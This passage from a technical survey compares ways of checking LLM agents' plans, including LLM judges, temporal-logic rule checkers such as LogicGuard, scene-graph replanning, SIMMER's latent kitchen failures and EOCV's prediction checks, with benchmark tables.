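| DeepSeek-R1, one pass | 136 | 64 | 0 |
| o4-mini, one pass | 160 | 40 | 12 |
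| o4-mini, repeated with DeepSeek-R1 as planner | 180 | 20 | 45 |
| Gemini 2.5, repeated with itself as planner | 178 | 22 | 2 |

A single pass of o4-mini catches 24 more errors than DeepSeek-R1 but also raises 12 more mistaken flags. The switch is worthwhile if a missed error is more than half as bad as a mistaken flag. The repeated version of o4-mini catches another 20 errors but adds 33 mistaken flags, so it is worth using over the single pass only if a missed error is at least 1.65 times as bad as a mistaken flag.

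Which judge is better therefore depends on the job. A cautious judge is better for filtering training data, where a missed error may only leave in an unnecessary trip across the kitchen, but a mistaken flag can delete a step the task needs. Before an action that a robot can't undo, missing an error is usually worse than flagging a correct step, so an aggressive judge is better. A more accurate judge can avoid most of this trade-off. Gemini 2.5 caught almost as many errors as the most aggressive combination, with hardly any mistaken flags.

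Some of the mistakes arose because the judges worked from a text log. In one recording, a person setting the table picks up and places one plate, then does the same with a second. A judge flagged the second pickup as a repetition. The log labels both objects "Plate", so a reader can't tell whether there were two, whereas an image would have shown both. The judges also had trouble over long stretches, and tended to miss the inefficiency when a person picked something up early and used it much later.

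Hariharan and colleagues acknowledge that the labels depend on subjective judgements about which actions are necessary. The scores measure agreement with those labels, which is weaker evidence than a robot completing the task by following the revised plan.

### A valid plan can still be out of date

No critic in these experiments received a new observation. In Blocksworld, the starting description stays true until the plan changes something, and the TEACh recordings list events that are already over. An action could be impossible, unnecessary or missing, but not outdated, so none of these scores measures how well a model detects outdated actions.

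VAL has the same limitation. If someone closed the fridge, VAL would still accept the five-step apple plan as valid until someone updated its description of the kitchen. It could then check the remaining actions from the current state, much as PLANEX1 did for a robot in 1971.

Checking a plan during a task means finding out what is true now and then reasoning about whether the remaining actions still follow from it. Tests on paper measure only the reasoning, which GPT-5 did almost perfectly. Finding out what is true can be much harder, as some models' poor results on Guo and colleagues' image checks showed.

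The step-by-step prompt would also need a change before an agent could use it in a kitchen, because the critic only predicts the state after each action. If the gripper misses the apple at action 2, the predicted state still has the robot holding it, and the critic will approve action 4 on that basis. The agent would have to replace the predicted state with an observed one before each check.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) tested four models on problems that took two to 30 actions. When inspecting the state before acting was optional, agents tended to skip it and commit to actions that were impossible or potentially dangerous. Impossible actions were the most common cause of failure, and the paper recommends blocking them with a validator. A validator that runs before every action would check each one even when the agent hasn't inspected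 the state.

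## LogicGuard: checking actions against learned rules

LogicGuard, which Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025) introduced as *LTLCrit*, uses an ordinary program to check each proposed action against a set of rules before the agent takes it. Unlike PLANEX1's rules, which people wrote by hand, most of LogicGuard's rules come from a language model that analyzes records of past runs and writes rules in a formal language.

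The critic model therefore works only between runs. During a run, actions are checked mechanically, so the same facts and the same action always produce the same result.

### One rule and two verdicts

The rules use linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences of events. It is the dominant language for specifying the safety of language-model agents, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*. LTL adds four operators to ordinary logic:

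- **G(p)**: p holds at every moment from now on.
- **X(p)**: p holds at the next moment.
- **F(p)**: p holds at some moment, now or later.
- **p U q**: p holds until q becomes true.

One of LogicGuard's rules for the video game Minecraft is:

G(has_wooden_pickaxe → X(¬craft_wooden_pickaxe))

The arrow means "if … then" and ¬ means "not". The record of a run alternates between observations and actions, so the "next moment" after an observation is the agent's next action. The rule therefore means that whenever the agent has a wooden pickaxe, its next action must not be to craft another.

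The checker uses 30 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has a log or is near a furnace, and a list of 20 possible actions. It doesn't use the game's full description of the world. A program called SPOT converts the rules into an automaton, a simple machine that reads a sequence one step at a time and detects when a rule has been broken.

Suppose the agent is holding a wooden pickaxe, and LogicGuard has learned two rules about mining. The first forbids mining stone without a pickaxe in hand. The second forbids mining iron ore without a stone or iron pickaxe. The agent proposes to mine stone. This doesn't break the first rule, because the agent is holding a pickaxe, and the second rule doesn't apply to stone. The checker therefore accepts the action, and the agent carries it out.

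The agent then proposes to mine iron ore. It still has only the wooden pickaxe, so the second rule applies. The checker blocks the action and reports which rule it would break. The agent has to choose another action, such as crafting a stone pickaxe.

Rules of this form use little of the logic's power, because they connect the present observation to the next action, which a list of if-statements could do just as well. LogicGuard's planner proposes only one action at a time, so it has no plan that could go out of date. But the same check would work on a longer plan, because it tests each action against the newest facts.

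### How the critic writes rules

The critic reads complete runs and adds or changes rules in response to three kinds of event. If the game rejected an action, such as mining a diamond without an iron pickaxe, the critic turns the rejection into a permanent rule. If the agent wasted actions, the critic writes a rule to prevent the waste. If the existing rules left the agent with no permitted action, the critic loosens them. A rule's condition must have been true at least once in the recorded runs, which stops the critic from writing rules for situations the agent has never encountered.

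One rule can cover a huge number of situations. Thirty yes-or-no facts allow up to about a billion combinations, and the pickaxe rule applies to half of them, although the agent may have met only a handful. The system can therefore learn a lot from a few runs, but a single mistaken rule can cause errors in many situations.

### Results in Minecraft and Behavior

In the Minecraft experiment, the agent had to mine a diamond, which requires collecting wood, making a wooden pickaxe, mining stone, making a stone pickaxe, mining and smelting iron, and making an iron pickaxe. Gokhale and colleagues added LogicGuard to two existing planners. InnerMonologue works step by step, much like ReAct. SayCan first filters out impossible actions, then has a language model score how useful each remaining action is. Both planners used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the critic was o3-mini.

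| Agent | Runs that reached a diamond | Average actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| SayCan | 0 of 5 | – |
| SayCan with LogicGuard | 5 of 5 | 45.4 |
| InnerMonologue | 4 of 5 | 45.5 |
| InnerMonologue with LogicGuard | 5 of 5 | 35.8 |

SayCan without LogicGuard never even made a wooden tool, because it kept choosing to explore. A gap of five runs to none would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. SayCan already had 19 hand-written rules that blocked impossible actions, such as making planks without logs. The learned rules must therefore have helped by excluding actions that were possible but useless.

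The rules did this by leaving the planner very little choice. Of the 15 rules learned for SayCan, 13 require one specific action. For example, an agent with logs but no planks must make planks. The critic was prompted to work out the steps needed to mine a diamond and write rules that would guide the agent through them, so it in effect wrote much of the plan in advance. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking actions and how much from this advance planning. Giving the planner the critic's steps as ordinary text, without a checker, would help separate the two.

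InnerMonologue needed 21% fewer actions with LogicGuard (the paper's text gives 23%). Its rate of failed actions fell from 23% to 4.5%, while the checker blocked 15%. If the 4.5% and 15% are both shares of all proposed actions, the planner still made bad proposals nearly as often as before, and the checker stopped about three-quarters of them. Some of the remaining failures came from facts that were too coarse. For example, "has fuel" is true for any kind of fuel, so the agent sometimes tried to burn a kind it didn't have.

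The second experiment used Behavior, a set of simulated household tasks. LogicGuard raised InnerMonologue's completion rate from 47% to 72%. Here the critic looked for the action that a failed run had repeated most often and wrote rules to block it when it was unnecessary. One example rule in its prompt forbids picking up an object that is already in the right place. A rule like that would have stopped RoboMemory from repeatedly picking up the CD it had already put in the drawer.

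However, Gokhale and colleagues reran the critic on the tasks that had failed, so some of the 25-point gain may come from extra attempts. A fairer baseline would give InnerMonologue the same number of attempts without rules. The result also doesn't show whether rules learned on one household task help with another.

### When rules block too much

A mistaken rule blocks an action every time the same facts hold, so asking the planner again can't help, whereas a language-model critic that wrongly rejects an action may accept it on the next attempt.

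Rules can also contradict each other, as two do in the final lists for both planners. One requires an agent with a log and no planks to make planks. The other requires an agent with an iron pickaxe in hand and no diamonds nearby to explore downward. An agent that meets both conditions would have to make planks and explore downward in a single action.

When the rules leave no permitted action, LogicGuard avoids a deadlock by ignoring the learned rules and applying only hand-written safety rules. InnerMonologue had no hand-written safety rules in Minecraft, so it would have continued unchecked. After the run, the critic examines the conflict and rewrites the rules responsible. The fallback doesn't detect a rule that blocks the best action but leaves several poor ones. Gokhale and colleagues found that a critic writing rules during a run tended to restrict the agent too much, which is one reason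 to keep it offline. They don't report how many of the blocked actions would have worked, so LogicGuard's rate of false rejections is unknown.

Critics without fixed rules can also block too much. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) compared ways of deciding whether a robot should accept a command. The constraint-based methods let through 26% to 39% of the unsafe commands. The language models let none through, but they held back too many safe commands to be practical, according to the paper. Even a correct rejection achieves little if the planner can't find an alternative. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), a verifier for tool-using agents blocked actions in up to 94% of episodes, and the agents often failed to revise them within the turn limit.

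The main advantage of a mechanical check is its low overhead, which was negligible compared with that of a model call in *Soteria* (2026), a system for tool-using agents. In the earlier example where 5% of actions would fail, checking was worthwhile only if a failure was worse than 2.1 unnecessary replans plus 22 checks. With a mechanical checker, the 22 checks add almost nothing, so most of the overhead comes from the unnecessary replans that false rejections cause.

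### VerifyLLM: the same logic before the robot moves

Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov (2025), in *VerifyLLM*, apply temporal logic to a whole household plan before the robot starts. A language model first translates the instruction into a formula. For "Heat water, add tea, serve", the formula is:

F(heat_water) ∧ F(add_tea) ∧ F(serve)

The symbol ∧ means "and", so all three things have to happen at some point. The formula does not restrict their order, so a plan that served the tea before heating the water would satisfy it.

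A language model then goes through the plan one action at a time. For each action, it receives up to five actions on either side and the terms of the formula, and it can keep the action, move it, remove it or insert a missing step. VerifyLLM also runs SPOT, but only to check that the formula is correctly written. No program tests the plan against the formula, so the verdict is a language model's judgement, as in most of the Blocksworld experiments, and lacks the certainty of LogicGuard's check.

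Grigorev and colleagues tested the method on plans for VirtualHome tasks that a very small model had written, with Claude as the checking model.

| Version | Order errors per plan | Missing actions per plan |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9.47 | 10.17 |
| Without the logic formula | 9.80 | 10.25 |
| Without the language model's check | 16.48 | 10.28 |

The language model's check accounts for nearly all the improvement in order, and the formula added little. Each plan from the complete system was still missing about ten actions.

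These scores measure similarity to a reference plan, so a plan that reaches the goal in a different way scores badly. The count of order errors compares the two plans position by position, so one extra step at the start can make every later step count as an error. Grigorev and colleagues don't report whether the corrected plans worked in the simulator.

VerifyLLM receives no observations, so it could not detect that the bowl in the apple task holds only pears. LogicGuard could block "pick up the apple" at that point if its facts included whether an apple was in view.

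### Comparing the kitchen with earlier scenes

Somebody has to choose LogicGuard's facts in advance. The system in *Towards Failure-Resilient Lifelong Learning Agents through Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning*, which Yu, Chae and colleagues (2026) presented at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, instead compares what the robot sees with scenes in which the same subtask was suitable. A subtask is a short step such as "pick up the pot". Before each one, the system does the following:

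1. It turns an image with depth information into a scene graph, which here also records each object's state.
2. It retrieves stored graphs for the same subtask and calculates how similar each one is to the current graph.
3. If the best match reaches a threshold, the robot carries out the subtask without a call to a language model.
4. Otherwise, GPT-4o examines the scene. If it judges the scene suitable, the system stores the new graph and the robot continues. If not, GPT-4o explains the problem and writes a new plan.

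In one example, the robot is about to put a mug in a coffee machine that already contains a cup. In the new plan, the robot puts the mug down, takes out the cup and picks the mug up again.

The similarity score is the average of three parts, each with a maximum of 1:

S = (S_node + S_edge + S_struc) / 3

S_node measures how well the objects and their states match. S_edge is the share of spatial relations the two graphs have in common. S_struc measures whether matching objects have a similar number of relations. The threshold was 0.85 in the main experiments.

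This score treats every difference alike, whether or not it affects the subtask. Suppose the stored scene for "pick up the pot" contains a pot on a counter, and the current scene also has a loaf of bread on the counter. Two of the three objects match, so S_node is 0.67. One of the two relations matches, so S_edge is 0.5. Even if S_struc is 1, the average is only 0.72, which is low enough to trigger a call to GPT-4o even though the bread doesn't affect the subtask.

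*Scene Graph-Guided Proactive Replanning for Failure-Resilient Embodied Agents* (Yu, Chae and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the system, in which the loaf would have triggered replanning directly. The 2026 version first asks GPT-4o whether the scene is suitable, so an unfamiliar but harmless scene requires only one extra call if GPT-4o answers correctly.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose a scene with ten objects differs from a stored one only because the fridge is closed. If the closed fridge still counts as a match for the open one, S_node can't fall much below 0.9, and the other two parts stay at 1. The total is about 0.97 or higher, so the robot goes ahead. Limiting the graph to relevant objects, as Yu and colleagues do, reduces this risk.

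The system also stores a scene as soon as GPT-4o approves it, before the robot has carried out the subtask. If the approval was wrong, similar scenes will pass later without a call to GPT-4o. The main experiments began with nothing stored, so the system compared new scenes with ones that GPT-4o had approved, even though the subtasks in those scenes may have failed.

The experiments used the 100 simulated failures in RoboFail and 150 further kitchen failures that Yu and colleagues designed. They compared the system with GPT-4o, which checked images before each subtask, and REFLECT-online, which checked after each one. The table shows how often the robot completed the task.

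| Method | RoboFail: failures detectable beforehand (68) | RoboFail: failures detectable only afterwards (32) | Additional kitchen failures (150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replanning | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with images, before each subtask | 49% | 43% | 50% |
| REFLECT-online, after each subtask | 69% | 65% | 67% |
| Scene graphs, before each subtask | 74% | 72% | 79% |

On the failures that were detectable beforehand, the scene-graph system completed only three more tasks than REFLECT-online, which could easily be chance, but it was faster, averaging 105 seconds against 131. On the additional kitchen failures, it completed 18 more tasks, which is harder to attribute to chance. The gap was much wider in the 2025 experiment, at 70% against 30%. Those scenarios were chosen to test whether a robot could anticipate irreversible failures, where checking beforehand should help most.

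When Yu and colleagues kept problem detection but removed the step in which GPT-4o explains the mismatch, the success rate fell from 76% to 38%.

Comparing scene graphs detected 94% of the RoboFail failures, averaged over three thresholds. But every scenario contained a failure, so a system that flagged every scene would have scored 100%. Yu and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. They show that calls to the language model became less frequent as the store of approved scenes grew, which suggests that unfamiliar scenes are mainly a problem early on.

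In another test, on 30 recorded failures of a real robot, GPT-4o detected 57% from images and 77% from scene graphs. When the prompt also listed the objects present, it detected 80% and 83%, respectively. Much of the scene graph's advantage in detection may therefore come from naming the objects.

### SIMMER: failures that appear after every step has passed

LogicGuard and the scene-graph system both test whether the next action is suitable now. *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) introduces a simulated kitchen for studying failures that such a test can miss. An immediate failure blocks the action, as when a robot tries to chop lettuce without a knife. A latent failure violates no precondition, and its effects appear only later. In the paper's main example, a robot slices raw chicken on a cutting board, cooks the chicken, then cuts salad vegetables on the same unwashed board. Every action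 succeeds, but the salad is contaminated. Lu and colleagues call a latent failure irreversible if no later action can repair it.

The simulator has 77 actions and 262 objects. It checks preconditions at every step and tracks hidden changes such as contamination. After the last step, it checks the kitchen for unsafe food and appliances left on. Six models each wrote complete plans for 100 cooking tasks, without feedback.

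| Model | Plans with an immediate failure | Plans with a latent failure | Plans with an irreversible failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 56% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 66% | 32% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 29% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | 52% | 45% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96% | 48% | 36% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 46% | 34% |

A low rate of immediate failure does not imply a low rate of latent failure. GPT-5.4 had one of the lowest immediate failure rates but the highest latent failure rate. These results date from March 2026, with GPT-5.4 set to low reasoning effort, so newer models or longer reasoning may do better.

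Lu and colleagues also used ReAct and InnerMonologue to give GPT-5.4 an update on the state of the kitchen after every step. In a separate test without updates, they used a "foresight" prompt to tell the model to predict each action's effects and look for hazards before adding the action to the plan.

| GPT-5.4 | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Plans without failures |
|---|---|---|---|
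| Complete plan, no feedback | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| InnerMonologue | 0.28 | 1.91 | 15% |
| ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Complete plan with foresight | 0.47 | 0.34 | 54% |

Step-by-step feedback nearly eliminated immediate failures but increased latent ones by more than 70%. Lu and colleagues suggest that replanning added actions, which created more opportunities for hidden hazards. A critic that enforced only each action's preconditions would also miss these hazards, because a contaminated cutting board doesn't prevent the next cut.

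Foresight reduced both kinds of failure, but the comparison is not entirely fair because GPT-5.4 also used high reasoning effort in the foresight runs, and the prompt named specific hazards, including the shared cutting board. An ablation suggests that naming hazards mattered. Asking the model only to keep track of the kitchen's state left latent failures unchanged at 1.13 per plan, while asking it only to check for hazards reduced them to 0.55.

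Temporal logic can express the cutting-board rule:

G(cut_raw_chicken → (¬cut_vegetables U wash_board))

LogicGuard's learned rules don't use the "until" operator, so they can't directly express a rule such as "after cutting raw chicken, the robot must not cut vegetables until it has washed the board". To enforce this rule, LogicGuard would need a fact such as "the board is contaminated". A camera can't see bacteria, so something would have to update that fact from the robot's past actions. The critic would also need knowledge of food hygiene, because cutting vegetables on a contaminated board would never produce an error message to learn from.

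The other two methods would also have difficulty here. An unwashed board may look much like a clean one in a scene graph. VerifyLLM uses at most five actions on either side of the one it is checking, but in one of GPT-5.4's plans the robot handled raw bacon at step 14 and touched the bread with unwashed hands at step 46.

Leaving the stove on is a different problem, because the mistake is a missing action and there is nothing for a checker to block at the time. Every plan in SIMMER ends with serving the food, however, so a rule of LogicGuard's usual form could block that last action until the robot has turned the stove off:

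G(stove_on → X(¬serve))

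## EOCV: comparing expected with observed outcomes to save model calls

LogicGuard tests each action against rules about the current facts. A planner can also predict the result of each action, so that a program can compare the prediction with what happens. If the two differ, the rest of the plan is probably outdated. Comparing two descriptions is easier than judging whether an action makes sense, so this check can use far less compute than the large-model critics in STMA and CLEA.

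In *As Expected?* (November 2026), Zhu and colleagues use such predictions to plan ahead with fewer model calls than step-by-step planning, without lowering performance. They call the method expectation-observation consistency verification (EOCV). The idea of testing a plan against its own predictions is older than this paper.

### AdaPlanner: a plan that contains its own tests

*AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) has a language model write its whole plan as a Python function. The function divides the task into subgoals, each ending with an assertion, a line of code that halts the program if a condition doesn't hold. For example, after the step that picks up a lettuce, the assertion tests whether the agent is holding it.

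When an assertion fails, the model receives a report of where the agent is, what it is holding, and its last three actions with their results. The model then rewrites the plan and chooses which step to resume from, so the agent doesn't have to restart the task.

In one ALFWorld task, the agent had to put clean lettuce on a dining table. The plan was to clean the lettuce as soon as the agent found it, without picking it up or going to a sink. The cleaning command failed, and the assertion halted the plan. Under the revised plan, the agent picked up the lettuce, carried it to the sink and cleaned it there.

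With GPT-3, AdaPlanner solved 91.8% of 134 ALFWorld tasks, while ReAct solved 61.9% with the same model. With GPT-3.5, AdaPlanner solved 81% of the tasks when it wrote its plans as code, but only 46% when it wrote them in ordinary language.

An assertion takes almost no compute to run, and Sun and colleagues test only at the end of each subgoal to limit model calls. An error early in a subgoal can therefore go unnoticed for several actions. The tests can also check only what code can read. The lettuce plan tests for cleaning by searching for the word "clean" in the game's reply, which works only if the environment returns predictable text.

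### A prediction for every action

EOCV checks single actions rather than subgoals, and its predictions are ordinary sentences. It works as follows:

1. In one call, the planner writes up to five actions. After each action, it writes the result it expects, such as "You pick up the apple from the counter."
2. The agent carries out the next action and receives the real observation.
3. A verifier compares the observation with the prediction. If they agree, the agent returns to 2 without calling the planner.
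4. If they disagree, the agent discards the remaining actions and calls the planner again with the latest observation.

In text games, the verifier is a small neural network that converts each sentence into a vector, called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

V(o, ô) = e(o) · e(ô) / (|e(o)| |e(ô)|)

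Here o is the real observation, ô is the predicted one, and e(·) is the embedding. The result passes if the score is above 0.6. Average reward changed little when Zhu and colleagues tried other thresholds. Token use rose slightly at both ends of the range, because a low threshold lets mismatches through and a high one causes needless replanning.

When the observation is an image, a vision-language model checks whether it matches the predicted sentence. This requires another call to a large model, whereas the embedding used in text games adds almost no computation. The experiments used the same model as planner and verifier.

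### Why searching actions are exempt

A planner can't predict what it will find in a closed drawer. A guess would usually be wrong, and the mismatch wouldn't indicate a problem with the plan. EOCV therefore omits the prediction for actions meant to gather information, which in ALFWorld include "look", "examine", "go to" and "open".

After a searching action, the agent may carry out more searching actions from the same plan, but it discards any other kind of action because the planner wrote it before the search results were available.

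In the apple task, going to the counter is a searching action, so under this rule the agent discards "pick up the apple" and calls the planner again once it can see the bowl up close. If the bowl holds apples, the next plan can be to pick one up, go to the fridge and open it. A third plan puts the apple on the shelf and closes the door. The agent carries out six actions with three planner calls instead of six. If the bowl holds pears, the planner receives this observation before the robot reaches for one, even though no prediction has failed.

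In an ALFWorld example from Zhu and colleagues, the agent was looking for a watch. In one call, the planner told it to go to drawer 4, open it, go to drawer 5 and open that. The watch was in drawer 5, and in the next call the planner told the agent to take it. These five actions took two planner calls, compared with five for ReAct, and used 44% fewer tokens than ReAct after weighting by price. But if the watch had been in drawer 4, the agent would still have gone on to drawer 5, because nothing checks whether a search has already succeeded.

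Searching actions made up 76% to 80% of actions in ALFWorld and about half of those in ScienceWorld, a text game set in a virtual laboratory. They made up about 59% in EB-Habitat, a simulated home that the agent sees through camera images. EOCV therefore leaves most actions in the two household environments unchecked.

Someone has to list the exempt actions in advance, which is easy when a game has only a dozen commands. The planner can also mark them itself. In a test on 400 ALFWorld actions, its marks agreed with the list more than 99% of the time. Using the planner's marks, the agent solved one fewer task out of 134 and used 8% fewer tokens.

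### The closed oven

In one ScienceWorld task, the agent had to heat the contents of a glass cup. The planner, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, wrote four actions: put the cup in the oven, close the oven, turn it on and wait. For the first action, it predicted, "You move the glass cup to the oven." The game returned a message that this was impossible because the oven wasn't open.

Both sentences are about moving something into an oven, but their similarity was too low to pass. The agent discarded the other three actions and called the planner, which had it open the oven and try again.

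Without the check, the same model turned on the empty oven, waited and then inspected it. The game accepted all three actions, so the agent received no sign after the failed move that anything was wrong.

In another task, GPT-5.5 wrote the same five-action plan for making sugar water with and without the check. The plan was to turn on the sink, fill a cup, add sugar, mix the contents and select the result. The game reported that the sink held no liquid. The unchecked agent put sugar into the empty cup and mixed it, while EOCV stopped after the failed attempt to fill the cup and made a new plan.

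EB-Habitat doesn't describe results in words. In one of its tasks, the planner told the robot to pick up a pear, take it to the sofa and put it there, but there was no pear. Without EOCV, the robot drove to the sofa and tried to put down a pear it wasn't holding. With EOCV, the verifier found that the image contradicted the prediction, and the robot didn't drive to the sofa.

### Rewards and tokens

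Zhu and colleagues compared EOCV with step-by-step planning and with a version that carries out each plan to the end without checking it. The table shows averages over three planner models for each text game and two for EB-Habitat. Rewards run from 0 to 100. In ALFWorld the reward is the percentage of tasks solved, while in the other two tests it includes partial credit. Token use is weighted by price and measured relative to step-by-step planning.

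| Method | ALFWorld reward | Tokens | ScienceWorld reward | Tokens | EB-Habitat reward | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 88.8 | 1.00 | 89.4 | 1.00 | 66.9 | 1.00 |
| Several actions, unchecked | 83.6 | 0.57 | 82.6 | 0.41 | 56.6 | 0.38 |
| Several actions, checked (EOCV) | 88.6 | 0.65 | 88.9 | 0.69 | 67.8 | 0.71 |

Planning several actions without checks saved the most tokens but lowered reward by 5 to 10 points. It scored lower than step-by-step planning with every model on every test. EOCV recovered nearly all of the lost reward and still used 29% to 35% fewer tokens than step-by-step planning.

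The loss from unchecked plans depended heavily on the planner, as the ScienceWorld results show.

| Planner | Step by step | Unchecked | EOCV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.3 | 92.9 | 94.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 86.5 | 76.0 | 86.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 87.4 | 78.8 | 85.4 |

Without checks, GPT-5.5 lost less than two points, while the other two models lost about nine and ten. With GPT-5.5, EOCV used 37% more tokens than unchecked planning, so the check may not be worth the extra tokens for a strong planner in a forgiving game. The check is more valuable on longer tasks. On EB-Habitat's long tasks, the smaller of the two planners scored 33.4 step by step, 19.7 unchecked and 34.5 with EOCV. On the basic tasks, it lost only 7.5 points when unchecked.

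Zhu and colleagues also combined EOCV with three existing methods for guiding an agent, including Reflexion. This gave 28 pairs of results, each comparing EOCV with step-by-step planning on the same test, model and guidance. EOCV scored 0.05 points higher on average (95% confidence interval: −0.34 to 0.43), and no pair differed by more than two points. EOCV used fewer tokens in all 28 pairs, saving between 6% and 46%.

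The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the pairs as independent although they share tasks and models. Still, the differences are small and go in both directions, which is good evidence that EOCV reduces performance little, if at all, on these tests.

### Where the tokens are saved

With EOCV, the planner reads the instructions and history once for several actions and, if it reasons before answering, produces one chain of reasoning for all of them. However, it also has to write the predictions, and some of the actions it writes are never carried out.

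Which saving is larger depends on the model. The table shows total tokens for 134 ALFWorld tasks. Based on each model's token prices, one input token counts as an eighth of an output token for Qwen3.5-9B and two-thirds for DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Planner | Method | Input tokens | Output tokens | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | Step by step | 6.15M | 1.95M | 2.72M |
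| Qwen3.5-9B, with reasoning | EOCV | 5.36M | 0.93M | 1.60M |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | Step by step | 5.52M | 0.11M | 3.79M |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, without reasoning | EOCV | 3.31M | 0.24M | 2.45M |

About nine-tenths of Qwen's saving came from output, mostly because the model reasoned less often. The average time per task fell from 194 seconds to 103. With EOCV, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote more than twice as much output because of the predictions, and it saved only on input.

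The distinction matters because many providers charge less for input that the model has recently processed. When Zhu and colleagues applied such a discount to the Qwen runs, EOCV's cost fell from 59% to 53% of the step-by-step cost, since the discount doesn't apply to reasoning. They didn't repeat the calculation for a model without reasoning. With such a model, EOCV saves only on input, so the discount could remove much of its advantage.

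### How much the predictions contribute

EOCV combines predictions with a special rule for searching actions. Ablations on ALFWorld with DeepSeek-V3.2 show what each part adds.

| Version | Reward | Weighted tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 94.8 | 3.79M |
| EOCV | 94.8 | 2.45M |
| EOCV with predictions for searching actions too | 94.8 | 3.96M |
| Several searching actions per call, no predictions | 94.8 | 3.23M |
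| Several actions of any kind, unchecked | 90.3 | 1.73M |

Without the exemption for searching actions, EOCV used more compute than planning step by step. The planner had to write predictions that were likely to fail, and each failure triggered a new plan.

In the version without predictions, the agent could take several search actions in a row but had to return to the planner after any other action. This rule achieved the full reward and about 40% of EOCV's reduction in model calls. Predictions accounted for the other 60% by letting the agent continue after actions such as picking something up.

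Another option is to replan only when the environment reports a failed action, as Otani and colleagues did with failed tool calls. Zhu and colleagues tested this option with one planner on each text game.

| Method | ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | ScienceWorld, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked | 86.6 | 76.0 |
| Replan after a reported failure | 88.1 | 81.2 |
| EOCV | 91.8 | 86.4 |
| Step by step | 91.8 | 86.5 |

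Replanning after reported failures used fewer tokens than EOCV but recovered only about half of the lost reward on ScienceWorld and a smaller share on ALFWorld. The two methods differed by five of the 134 ALFWorld tasks, which could be chance. Otani and colleagues found no such loss in their question-answering tasks.

It is unclear how much of EOCV's lead here comes from its predictions. The oven and the sink both produced an error message, so the simpler method of replanning after reported failures would have caught both. EOCV also discards actions that follow a search, which could explain part of the lead. Adding that rule to the simpler method would show whether predictions improve the reward or only save tokens.

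On ALFWorld, EOCV also scored higher than AdaPlanner and used fewer tokens when both ran on Qwen3.5-9B.

### Checking predictions against images

Two graduate students labelled 300 pairs of predictions and observations from each test. On ALFWorld, the embedding verifier made no mistakes. On ScienceWorld, it had 96% precision and 100% recall. A language model did about as well but raised total token use by 6% on ALFWorld and 15% on ScienceWorld. These games use a small set of stock replies, so the result may not hold for more varied text.

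Checking outcomes from images was harder. Zhu and colleagues called a case easy if the action failed and left the room unchanged, and hard if the action succeeded, so the verifier had to recognize what had changed. The verifier, Qwen3.6-Flash, was right in 202 of 232 easy cases (87%) and 44 of 68 hard ones (65%).

The published precision and recall fit these counts exactly if every easy case was a real mismatch and every hard case a real match. If so, the verifier wrongly accepted 30 of 232 mismatches and wrongly rejected 24 of 68 matches. Of the 74 outcomes it accepted, only 44 (59%) were real matches. It was right in 82% of cases, while a verifier that rejected everything would have been right in 77%.

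EOCV still matched step-by-step planning on EB-Habitat, because neither mistake does much harm there. A false acceptance may waste a few actions, and a false rejection only makes the agent plan again, as a step-by-step agent would have done.

The image check itself may save little. With Qwen3.6-Flash, about 60 of every 100 actions were searching actions, 10 passed the check and 30 failed it, so the agent made 40 checks and avoided at most 10 planner calls. Checking saves compute only if each check uses less than a quarter as much as a planner call, even before counting the compute used to write the predictions. Much of the saving on EB-Habitat probably came from grouping searching actions, which needs no verifier. Zhu and colleagues tested grouping without the verifier only on ALFWorld.

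### When everything happens as predicted

A plan can fail even though every prediction comes true. If the planner tells the robot to pick up a pear when the task calls for an apple, it will predict that the robot is holding a pear, and the check will pass. The RoboMemory agent that kept picking up a CD it had already put away would also have passed, since each time it would have been holding the CD, as predicted. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent result doesn't show the strategy is right, and suggest adding a separate check on progress towards the goal.

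EOCV would probably have done better in RoboMemory's tomato task, where the agent was still holding the knife. The planner would have predicted a slice in the gripper, but the image would have shown a knife.

The prediction also covers only the latest action. If the robot picks up the apple as expected but the image shows a box blocking the fridge, the check passes, whereas plan monitoring could catch the problem. Like any check that runs after an action, this check can't prevent an irreversible action.

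### When it pays to guess ahead

EOCV avoids guessing what a search will find. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, measured what happens when a planner does guess. In their main test, the agent had to reach a coin in a nine-room building. It knew which room held the coin but not how the rooms were connected.

A cautious agent planned only as far as it had observed, for example to the next unexplored room. A bold agent assumed the missing connections, planned all the way to the coin, and replanned when the game rejected a move. The researchers ran both kinds on three models.

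The two strategies solved similar shares of the problems. Without information about the building, the bold agents had far more failed attempts than the cautious agents and made almost as many model calls, because most of their guesses were wrong. When they received statistical hints, such as that one room lay west of another 83% of the time, they needed about 40% fewer calls than the cautious agents but still had more failed attempts.

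That comparison favours the bold agents, since the cautious ones didn't receive the hints. The hints were also accurate, because Huang and colleagues calculated them from the test problems. The models treated likely connections almost as facts, so misleading hints could seriously hurt their performance. A mixed strategy, in which the planner started boldly and became cautious after a set number of failures, reduced failed attempts while needing about as many calls as the bold planner.

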